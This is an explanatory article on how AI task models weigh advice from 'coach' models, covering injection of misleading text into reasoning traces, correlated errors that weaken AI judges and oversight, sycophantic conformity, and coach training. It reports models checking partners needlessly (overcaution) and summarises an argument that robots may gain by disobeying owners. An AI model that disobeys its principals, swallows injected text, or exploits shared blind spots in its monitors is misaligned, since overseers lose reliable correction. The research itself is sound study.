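Recoverability is how often a model returns to a correct answer after misleading text enters its reasoning. It is a test score and not the recovery rate r. The test has four steps:

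1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly on its own.
2. Cut off its reasoning at the start, or 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through.
3. Add the phrase "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the model's reasoning about a different question.
4. Let the model continue, and check its answer to the original question.

If the model just continues the inserted text, it answers the wrong question. Average recoverability was 74.9% on mathematics problems that all 15 models could reliably solve. Models with higher ordinary scores were often worse at recovering, as these four show (all figures are percentages).

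| Model | Mathematics score alone | Recoverability | Text inserted at the start | Same, with the opening paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 55.0 |

AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics score of all 15 models but recovered only a third of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B nearly always recovered. Li and Goyal trace part of this difference to how developers trained the models.

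Most models did worst when the misleading text came at the start. A model usually begins by restating the question, and keeping that first paragraph in place helped a great deal, even though it added no information. For R1-Qwen-32B, it raised recoverability from misleading text at the start from 21.0% to 74.5%. Many of the failures seem to happen because the model loses track of the question. A coach's message could guard against this by beginning with a short restatement of the task.

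Unlike ordinary bad advice, the inserted text concerns an entirely different question and has no label showing that someone else wrote it. Scores were similar when the text came from other models, so the models were not fooled merely because it resembled their own writing. A labelled message in a tool result would probably be easier to resist, but the test did not include one. The results are mainly a reason not to put a coach's words into the reasoning trace.

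#### The guidability test

Guidability is how often a model solves problems beyond its ability when given the start of a stronger model's reasoning. For each model, Li and Goyal chose problems it solved at most once in eight attempts. They placed the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's reasoning at the start of the weaker model's reasoning and let the weaker model continue. Five of the 15 models solved too many of the mathematics problems for this test, leaving ten models.

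No model scored above 9.2% on the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten models. Even this may overstate the benefit of the guidance, because a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would score 12.5% on it without help. On problems chosen separately for each model, the average score was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the guiding texts already contained the correct answer. Some models were given the correct answer, rejected it and then gave a wrong one.

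To test whether unfamiliar writing was the obstacle, the researchers also gave the models guidance on problems they could already solve. The models got at least 98% of these right, so the guidance did little harm. This doesn't show that the models used the guidance, because they could have ignored it and solved the problems themselves.

Guidability was much higher for programming, at up to 47.3% on the shared problems. To see why, Li and Goyal ended the model's reasoning right after the guidance and made it answer. When the guidance was long, most models did at least as well this way as when they could keep reasoning. The guidance evidently contained much of the solution, perhaps as a draft of the program, and some models did worse with further reasoning because they overrode it. The higher scores are therefore only weak evidence that the models can build on another model's ideas.

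All 15 models have at most 32 billion parameters and, like those in *Feedback Friction*, date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better on both kinds of test, as Gemini's results with planted mistakes suggest. Recoverability varied widely between models of similar strength, so a developer should measure it for the task model they plan to use.

### Understanding, acceptance and ability

A task model can fail to use good advice because it misunderstands the advice, does not accept it or cannot carry it out. Misunderstanding seems to be the least common cause when the message is clear and labelled. For example, Scout could explain the feedback about the rectangle accurately before repeating its mistake. The recoverability failures are closer to misunderstanding, since the model mistakes text about one question for part of its work on another.

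A task model's failure to accept advice is clearest when it has everything it needs, such as when it returns to a GPQA option that the feedback has ruled out or rejects a correct answer in a guide's reasoning. But refusing advice is sometimes right, as it probably was with wheat, so a developer should not try to eliminate refusal.

Limited ability best explains the low guidability scores in mathematics and much of the shortfall on AIME and in base-16 multiplication. It also fits the results for Qwen3-8B, which gained most when the feedback explained how to fix the mistake. It probably explains Scout's second answer about the rectangle too, because Scout accepted the correction but could not work out the new region.

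The causes need different fixes, and a developer can tell them apart by rerunning a failed task from the point where the advice arrived. Suppose the coach points out the New York setting and the agent goes back to the parser. The developer could first ask the agent what the setting implies for a time half an hour after midnight in UTC. If the agent gets this wrong, the coach needs to explain the setting more fully.

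If the agent gets it right, the developer could put the same fact, that the test should run in UTC, in the user turn instead. If the agent then fixes the test, it had understood the advice but not accepted it, so the coach should supply stronger evidence. If the agent still fails, it probably lacks the ability, and the coach should give it the exact line to change or pass the task to a stronger model.

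## How much weight the advice should get

A task model can interpret the coach's message correctly and still give it the wrong weight. The models in *Feedback Friction* often gave too little weight to correct feedback, but a model can also give too much to wrong advice. A developer can use probability theory to calculate the right weight exactly if they know three rates: how often the task model is right, how often the coach objects to its mistakes, and how often the coach objects to its correct work.

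### What one objection is worth

Suppose the task model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of problem. The coach objects to 80% of its wrong answers (the detection rate) and 20% of its right ones (the false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong, so the coach objects to 140 right answers and 240 wrong ones. An answer it objects to is therefore right with probability 140/380, or 0.37. The coach does not object to the other 560 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so an answer in this group is right with probability 560/620, or 0.90.

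This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in the light of evidence. If a is the task model's accuracy, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(right after an objection) = a·f / [a·f + (1 − a)·h]

P(right after silence) = a·(1 − f) / [a·(1 − f) + (1 − a)·(1 − h)]

The coach's effect is easier to see in odds, the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. An objection multiplies the odds by f/h, which here is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.58. If a coach objects to right and wrong answers equally often, its objections leave the odds unchanged and carry no information, however well they are worded.

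Now suppose the two models have blind spots in common, and the coach detects only 40% of the task model's mistakes.

| Detection rate | Probability right after an objection | Probability right after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.76 |

An objection now leaves the answer slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and silence raises the probability that it is right only from 70% to 76%. A developer who had measured the coach on some other model's mistakes might use the first row by accident and treat unchallenged answers as 90% reliable. Silence also counts as evidence only if the coach reviewed the answer, and a coach that speaks on a schedule may not have reached that step.

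### Why repeating an objection adds little

If the agent in the date example keeps working on the parser, the coach may object again. Treating the second objection as new evidence would divide the odds that the parser is at fault by four again, lowering the probability from 0.37 to 0.13. Treating a third objection the same way would lower it to 0.04.

That calculation is valid only if the objections are independent, given whether the answer is right. A coach that reads much the same transcript twice will usually repeat its objection, even when the objection is mistaken. Suppose that after objecting once, the coach objects again 95% of the time if the answer is wrong and 90% of the time if it is right. The second objection then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.90/0.95, so the probability falls only from 0.37 to 0.36.

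Running the coach several times from scratch has the same weakness. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined repeated numerical estimates from 15 models. Repeated estimates from one model varied independently around that model's average for each question. Taking more estimates averages out this variation but doesn't correct any error in the average itself.

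Task models may give a repeated objection too much weight. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) separately varied how many times an answer appeared and how many speakers gave it, and found that repeated text alone can act like pressure from a majority. The software that delivers the coach's messages could therefore replace an old objection with the new one instead of keeping both. A second objection deserves more weight when it rests on new evidence, such as a test the agent has run in the meantime.

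### From doubt to revision

A probability of 0.37 means that the answer is probably wrong, but the task model's next answer might be no better. Suppose that revising repairs a wrong answer with probability 0.4 and breaks a right one with probability 0.2. If q is the current probability that the answer is right, revising leads to a right answer with probability

0.8·q + 0.4·(1 − q)

This exceeds q when q is below 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67. The table applies the rule to objections from the first coach, which detects 80% of mistakes.

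| Probability right before the objection | After the objection, if kept | If revised | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.55 | Revise |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Keep |

The same objection from the same coach should change the task model's answer in the first case but not in the second, where the model should become much less confident but still keep its answer. Keeping the answer is only slightly better in the second case. If revision repaired half of all wrong answers, the threshold would rise to 0.71 and revising would be slightly better.

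A task model that starts at 70% accuracy and revises after every objection from the coach reaches 76.8%, a gain of 6.8 percentage points. The recovery–disruption formula gives the same figure, with a recovery rate of r = 0.32 and a disruption rate of d = 0.04. If blind spots shared by the two models halve the rate at which the coach detects errors, the gain falls to 2.0 points.

### How often models make the same mistakes

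Correlated errors are difficult to measure because two accurate models agree most of the time anyway. If each is right on 90% of questions, they will both be right on 81% even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). For multiple-choice questions, it has three steps:

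1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Calculate the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.
3. Divide the excess of observed over expected agreement by the largest excess possible:

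CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would. For two models with 90% accuracy and four options per question, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is 0.46. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and CAPA. Some of this reflects accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. A coach with the same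 bias would miss mistakes in a task model that resembles it.

They also compared 130 models, grouping them by accuracy and pairing only models from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend across 349 models on one leaderboard.

#### Newer models

The trend matters because developers tend to want the most capable coach they can afford. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two responses. The judges were 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

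Correlation this strong makes a second opinion much less useful. Take two judges that are each right 92% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the second would be right on 92% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it is right on only about 40% of them. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. Judges with unrelated errors are right 99% of the time when they agree, but these would be right only 95% of the time, which makes a shared verdict wrong about seven times as often.

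An objection from a coach as able as the task model is a good reason to look again, even if the two tend to make the same errors. When two equally accurate judges choose different responses, each is right half the time, however correlated their errors are. Correlated errors do make objections rarer, and they make the absence of an objection weaker evidence that the response is right.

Several coaches are worth fewer than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

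n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. The three leading models are worth 1.4 independent judges by this formula, and ten small open-weight ones, with a correlation of 0.21, are worth 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.2. A majority vote can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

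#### Choosing a coach with different mistakes

Using the same model as task model and coach is the riskiest choice. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models that checked wrong answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own, even though they weren't told which model had written each one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that strong models also accepted more wrong solutions from their own model family, and that having a model from a different family check the solutions had the greatest potential benefit.

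Using a coach from a different supplier may not be enough to avoid shared errors if both models are leading ones. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as those of three Gemini models with each other (0.40). A difference in capability mattered much more, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading and small open-weight judges. But the small judges were only 66% accurate, and a panel that mixed both kinds chose correctly less often (91.5%) than the three leading models did (93.3%). A small coach is therefore less likely to repeat a leading task model's mistakes, but it makes many more mistakes overall.

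These studies measured answers and verdicts, not coaching, and they do not show why models make the same errors. Learning from similar text is one possible cause, but some questions mislead everyone, and a wrong answer key can make correct models appear to share a mistake. A coach can also read something the task model has not, such as the test's settings, which gives it evidence that does not depend on either model's training.

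### A consistency parameter for feedback

Well before language models could take advice, researchers studied how much a learning machine should trust its teacher. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) considered an agent that learns a game by reinforcement learning while a person labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods converted each label into a reward, so the developer had to choose how many points a "right" was worth. Griffith and colleagues instead treated the label as evidence about which action is best.

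Their method gives the teacher a consistency, C, the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a good one is

C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.80 and two give 0.94. With C = 0.55, reaching 0.94 takes 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. At C = 0.5, the labels have no effect.

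When only one action can be best, the agent multiplies its own probability for each action by the probability from the feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent in the date example gives 0.7 to editing the parser and 0.3 to opening the settings, and a coach with C = 0.8 labels the parser edit wrong. The probabilities from the feedback are then 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the parser edit ends up at 0.37, the same as in the first calculation. The two calculations agree because C = 0.8 implies a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The agent needs two separate rates for a coach that misses many errors but rarely raises false alarms.

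Griffith and colleagues tested the method on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. On a scale where 0 is the score of the agent learning alone, the method scored 0.77 on Pac-Man with frequent, perfect feedback, and the best alternative scored 0.58. With feedback half the time and C = 0.8, it did better than the alternatives on Frogger but not on Pac-Man. Its main advantage was that it stayed near or above the score of the agent learning alone in every condition, while each of the other methods fell below that score at least once.

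The method is risky for coaching because it assumes that the teacher always knows the right action and that errors occur at random as the label travels to the agent. Under that assumption, enough labels will always reveal the right action. But a coach with a fixed misconception would give the same wrong label every time, and the formula would make that label look nearly certain to be right. The developer should count a repeated label once, or measure C separately for each kind of problem so that a misconception shows up as a low value.

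### When deferring helps and when it costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related case, in which a robot's owner knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to learn what she wants from her orders. The robot can obey each order literally, or estimate her preferences from all her orders so far and do what seems best for her.

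"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot acting on the best possible estimate of what its owner wants never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the owner never makes a mistake. The robot can gain only by sometimes disobeying. The more erratic the owner is, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

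The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the owner might care about. If the model leaves something out, the robot obeys too little and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant things, the robot errs towards obedience but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience while their models are unreliable.

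The agent in the date example has such a gap. If it considers only faults in the parser, none of its explanations fit a message about time zones, so it may dismiss good advice as noise. Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. Under one of their estimation methods, the robot should nearly always follow the first order it receives, so if its model favors disobeying that order, this is a sign that the model lacks something. Similarly, a task model could treat advice it can't explain from a reliable coach as a hint that its list of explanations is too short.

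A task model has less reason to defer to a coach than to an owner, because the owner defines what counts as success and the coach is only another judge of how to achieve it. It makes sense for the task model to favor the coach's advice where the coach has better information or a better record, but never where the advice conflicts with what the user asked for.

### Models compared with the calculation

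*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Bayes' rule. A model chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it which latitude another model had chosen, along with that model's stated accuracy, and it gave a final answer. They had invented the other model, so they could set its choice and accuracy freely.

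With two options, the model should ideally switch only if its confidence in its first choice is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table shows when Gemma 3 12B switched if the researchers hid its first answer from it.

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Ideal: switch below a confidence of | Observed: usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

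The model usually adopted the answer of an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions, which is no better than chance, unless it was at least 77% confident in its own answer. On average, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far, which is close to the right amount.

Showing the model its first answer had the opposite effect. It switched after opposing advice 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence even when the adviser gave no opinion, so the model was treating its own earlier words as evidence. The two errors partly cancelled, so its final confidence was fairly close to the ideal. A task model working through a long transcript sees much of its own earlier writing, so both errors probably affect coaching. GPT-4o made both errors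 too, but these models are now old.

#### Giving up correct answers

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on questions they had answered correctly on their own. The researchers told the models that either one or four other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the models adopted that answer.

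| Questions | One wrong model | Four wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Switching answers is sometimes reasonable. A model that is unsure of a date should probably defer to four others that agree, and here the model had no information about the others' reliability. Some of its correct answers were also lucky guesses. Kumaran and colleagues' results are better evidence of excessive deference because their models were given the adviser's accuracy.

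Hussain and Nielbo also tried to make the models less easily swayed. They measured resistance, which is how often a model keeps a correct answer when the others are wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it accepts a correct answer when its own was wrong. Five methods that asked for an immediate answer improved one measure but worsened the other. The strongest raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Even an instruction to judge the question on its merits and change answers only for a reason the model could name raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7.

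Unlike the other instructions, asking the model to work through the question first raised both resistance and receptivity, but only where the model could derive the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, the instruction made no clear difference to either. Without a way to test the claim, an instruction can only make the model more or less likely to accept advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.

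Models also differ widely in how easily advice sways them. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites a test by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, the more accurate models were harder to sway on MMLU and GPQA, but size made no difference.

#### Decisions with known odds

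*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) is the closest comparison with current models. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and decides three times whether to rely on it, check its work, help it or take over. Each scenario gives all the probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice at every step.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 56.5% to 81.5% for the other six models. Their errors were often in how cautious they were. For example, after a partner failed, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly moved to a safer contract but chose a more expensive one than the risk justified.

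The models also checked their partner too often. In 32 scenarios where a check was not worth its price, Sonnet paid for one in 29 and Gemini in 26. Of the 108 needless checks across all the models, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have changed the next decision.

In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule implies. This fixed some mistakes and caused others. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, corrected six of eight errors but made five new ones. Telling a task model how reliable its coach is therefore won't guarantee that the model acts accordingly.

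### Confidence before and after the message

The calculations start from the probability that the task model is right, and the obvious way to estimate it is from the model's own confidence. Raw confidence is often too high. Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities and had to divide the log-odds by 3.3 before the confidence matched its accuracy reasonably well. With two options, that turns a confidence of 99% into 80%. A written statement such as "I am 90% sure" may be better or worse calibrated than token probabilities, so it needs its own correction.

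The developer should measure the task model's confidence before the coach gives advice. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* reports that when models abandoned a correct answer, they gave the wrong replacement an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06. A system that accepts a revision because the task model is now confident in it would accept nearly all of these mistakes.

The coach's stated confidence can also lead the task model to trust it too much or too little. Hussain and Nielbo's models were less likely to follow wrong models that claimed to be certain (18.6% on MMLU) than ones that just stated the answer (22.8%), and slightly more likely to follow ones that added a one-line reason (24.9%). But Dubois and colleagues found that models were more sycophantic when users expressed certainty. The effect may depend on who is speaking, so a confidence level in the coach's message is most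 useful to software that can compare it with the coach's record.

### Setting the weight in practice

A coach's reliability varies with the subject, so a single trust level will be wrong for nearly every subject. The numbers in this table are invented, assuming that the task model is right 70% of the time in each subject and that the threshold for revising is 0.67, as before.

| Kind of problem | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability right after an objection | Without a check |
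|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and time zones | 80% | 20% | 0.37 | Revise |
| Program structure | 60% | 30% | 0.54 | Revise |
| The company's booking rules | 30% | 30% | 0.70 | Keep |

*CauTion* (2026) sets weights in a similar way for a language model and a group of statistical algorithms that look for causes in data. It measures each source's accuracy at finding causal links and at finding their direction, and computes a separate weight for each task. The weight depends on the cube of the source's accuracy above chance. Against a source with 70% accuracy, one with 80% gets 77% of the weight and one with 60% gets 11%. The cube strongly favours the better source, but it is a design choice and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

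The record has to include outcomes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on a model's advice to its reliability when they learned the right answers, but did not adjust it significantly when they didn't learn them. A task model rarely finds out during a task whether the advice was right, so the developer has to build the record from finished tasks. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the coach's reliability. A coach that caught 8 of 10 mistakes could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, while catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71–87%.

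Checking the coach's claim is often better than accepting or rejecting it without a check. Suppose the task model can check perfectly whether its answer is right, and revises only wrong answers. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.7, this raises the chance of success after an objection from 0.55 to 0.62. With a prior of 0.9, it rises from 0.69 to 0.82. The check helps more in the second case because most of the answers are right and blind revision would break some of them. Checking is worthwhile in the date example because opening the settings file takes one step. It isn't worthwhile when it takes an hour or wouldn't change what the agent does next.

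Anthropic's suggested instructions for its advisor tool follow much of this reasoning. They tell the task model to "give the advice serious weight", but to adapt if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. This default is sensible when the advisor is the stronger model, but poor for a light coach that raises many false alarms. The instructions also warn that a passing test is not evidence against the advice, since the test may not cover the problem the advisor raised. That warning applies to the patch that adds a day to every date, but it is too strong as a general rule. If a test would fail were the advisor right, then passing it is good evidence against the advice.

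When the task model calls the coach model again because its evidence conflicts with the advice, the second reply comes from the same source as the first, so it should count for little if it only repeats the advice. It is more informative if it addresses evidence that the first reply did not take into account.

Since models handle explicit probabilities unevenly, the developer can also leave part of the weighing to software. The software can look up the coach's record for the kind of problem, withhold the coach's objections where that record is no better than chance, and require a check before any change that is hard to undo. The task model then only has to judge whether the available evidence supports the claim. In the date example, that means reading one line of the settings.

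## Training the coach and the task model to work together

Few of the coaches and task models described so far were trained to give or take advice, so training may fix some of their failures. Developers can train the coach, the task model or both. Training only the coach is easiest because it doesn't require access to the task model's weights.

### Rewarding a coach for results

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, describe a method named Advisor Models. The coach is a small model with public weights, and the task model is frozen, meaning that its weights never change. Each round of training has four steps:

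1. The coach reads a task and writes several different pieces of advice, for example eight.
2. The task model attempts the task once with each piece of advice in its context.
3. A program scores each attempt, for example by checking the final figure on a tax return.
4. The training procedure adjusts the coach's weights to make the advice that led to higher scores more likely.

The last step uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each piece of advice with the others for the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose the coach writes eight messages for the date example and the agent fixes the test after three of them. If a fix scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.375, so the three successful messages get 1.29 each and the other five get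 −0.77. Training then makes the coach more likely to write messages like the successful three and less likely to write messages like the others.

The coach learns nothing from a task if the task model succeeds after all eight of the coach's messages or fails after all eight. Asawa and colleagues therefore removed software tasks that the task model never solved in five attempts without advice, leaving 56 of 100. A single attempt is a noisy test of advice, because the task model may fail despite good advice or succeed despite bad advice. Averaging several attempts per message would reduce the noise, but it was too expensive, since training on 200 tasks for 20 rounds with eight messages each already takes 32,000 calls to the task model. To save money, Asawa and colleagues trained the coach with cheap task models and then paired it with stronger ones.

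In a variant used for complex tasks, the task model first makes an attempt without advice. The coach comments on the attempt, and the task model revises it. The coach's job is then closer to checking than to solving, but each task needs a second call to the task model.

They tested this variant on tax calculations, giving the model a person's details and the official filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with a small untrained coach and 76.8% with the trained one, so the coach helped only after training. The trained coach also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training, from 67.2% to 85.6%. However, the test had only 25 problems, so GPT-4.1 mini's gain of 12 percentage points is equivalent to three problems.

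#### Fewer steps in software tasks

In the software tests, the coach's reward depended on speed as well as success. A failed task earned 0, and a solved one earned

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

A fix in 10 steps earned 0.875, and one in 20 steps earned 0.75. The coach gave advice at the start and after every five steps.

With an untrained coach, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but its success rate also fell, from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained coach, it kept most of the reduction in steps and its success rate did not fall. The table also includes two models that were not part of the training.

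| Task model | Steps alone | Steps with trained coach | Saving | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | 24.6% | 61.2% in both cases |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 | 17.0% | No reported loss |
| GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 12.3% | 78.4% alone, 79.6% with the coach |

The paper's abstract gives the saving for Gemini 3 Pro as 24.6%, but that figure matches the saving for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The savings leave out the coach's computation. All 49 test tasks came from a single software library, so the coach may have learned to navigate that library. With so few tasks, the test could also have missed a small loss of accuracy.

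In one printed example, the untrained coach wrote a plan with several steps and a sample fix. After training, it gave a single command that searches the code for the relevant word. The shorter message contains far fewer claims and gives the agent something to check.

#### Where a trained coach adds little

A coach helps most when it can learn something the task model doesn't know. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, a trained coach raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. GPT-5 scored 46.2 without a coach and gained 1.6 points with one. On a standard set of mathematics problems, training a coach for GPT-4o mini brought no significant gain.

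Training the task model directly is more effective than training a coach when the developer has access to the task model's weights. With Qwen2.5 7B on the Kalamang test, direct reinforcement learning raised the score from 31.2 to 42.4, while training a smaller coach raised it to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from direct training.

### What the coach learns to write

The kind of advice a coach learns to give depends on the tasks that determine its reward. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a coach to write notes on a task model's attempt, which the task model read before trying again. The coach and the task model started as copies of the same small model, and only the coach's weights changed. One of the tests was FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes and has to discover some of the rules. The task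 model won 7.4% of games alone, 23.4% with an untrained coach and 65.4% with a trained one. It won 36.5% when it reread its own first attempt without a coach, so here too an untrained coach was a poor choice.

The second attempt used the same map as the first, so the coach could earn its reward by writing down a route. One of the printed notes lists the positions of the obstacles and a complete path. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the coach for success on other maps, it wrote general rules and a strategy, and the task model did much better on new maps. A developer who wants a coach to be useful beyond its training tasks should score its advice on tasks the coach has not seen.

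Gains in mathematics were smaller. Training the coach raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.9% to 82.9%. Without a coach, accuracy was 75.8%. The coach was instructed to record possible answers, so part of its contribution may have come from solving the problems itself.

Training also fits the advice to a particular task model. In Polezhaev and colleagues' research tasks, one task model benefited most from advice on what to search for, while another benefited more from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. Advice to answer could make the first model stop too early. This is another reason to retest the coach after changing the task model.

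*AdviSD* (2026) analyses another difficulty, using a coach that learns from corrections to its advice after failed tasks. Each update changes the advice, which changes the later failures and so the corrections available for training. In the paper's simplified model, advice affects the outcome in some situations but not in others. Failures in situations where advice makes no difference still produce corrections, but these are weaker evidence about which advice is better. Once the coach has learned to prevent most of the avoidable failures, more of its training will come from these less useful cases.

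### Teaching the task model when to change its mind

A task model that ignores its coach gains little even if the coach is well trained, but always obeying is dangerous when the coach is bad. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes a way to train models to avoid both problems. Two small models discussed trivia questions, with several alternative replies generated at each turn, some more open to persuasion than others. Each reply earned a point if it contained the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. A reply that only disagreed could therefore score well if it led to the right answer later.

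They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. One version learned only from examples of accepting good corrections, one only from examples of resisting bad ones, and one from equal numbers of both. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 70B on new dialogues.

| Training | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
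| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training on both kinds of example improved both abilities, whereas most of the instructions in Hussain and Nielbo's tests improved one at the expense of the other. Training only for resistance almost eliminated useful corrections. It didn't even help this model keep its correct answers, perhaps because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions.

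Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied when a smaller model with the balanced training changed its answer. They could predict this with 95.9% accuracy from the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. This protects the model from a coach that is merely forceful, but the model's trust is not calibrated, because its decision doesn't depend on the coach's past reliability. In the date example, an agent trained this way could still reject the correct diagnosis if it gave a time zone error a very low probability.

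#### Training only on bad guidance

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether a model can learn to reject bad guidance without seeing any good guidance in training. Each task came with a written plan, which another model had made either helpful or misleading. They first trained the model to imitate correct solutions when given misleading plans. They then used reinforcement learning, again with misleading plans, to reward correct answers. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy in per cent on 30 competition mathematics problems.

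| Stage | No plan | Helpful plan | Misleading plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.7 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| After imitation | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 80.0 | 56.7 |

After the first stage, misleading plans did much less harm, but helpful ones no longer helped. A model that ignores every plan does as well in this training as one that rejects only bad plans, so the examples don't teach it to tell good plans from bad ones. After reinforcement learning, helpful plans raised accuracy by 6.7 points over no plan, half the 13.3-point gain before training, but misleading plans also became somewhat more harmful again. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so these changes involve only a few problems.

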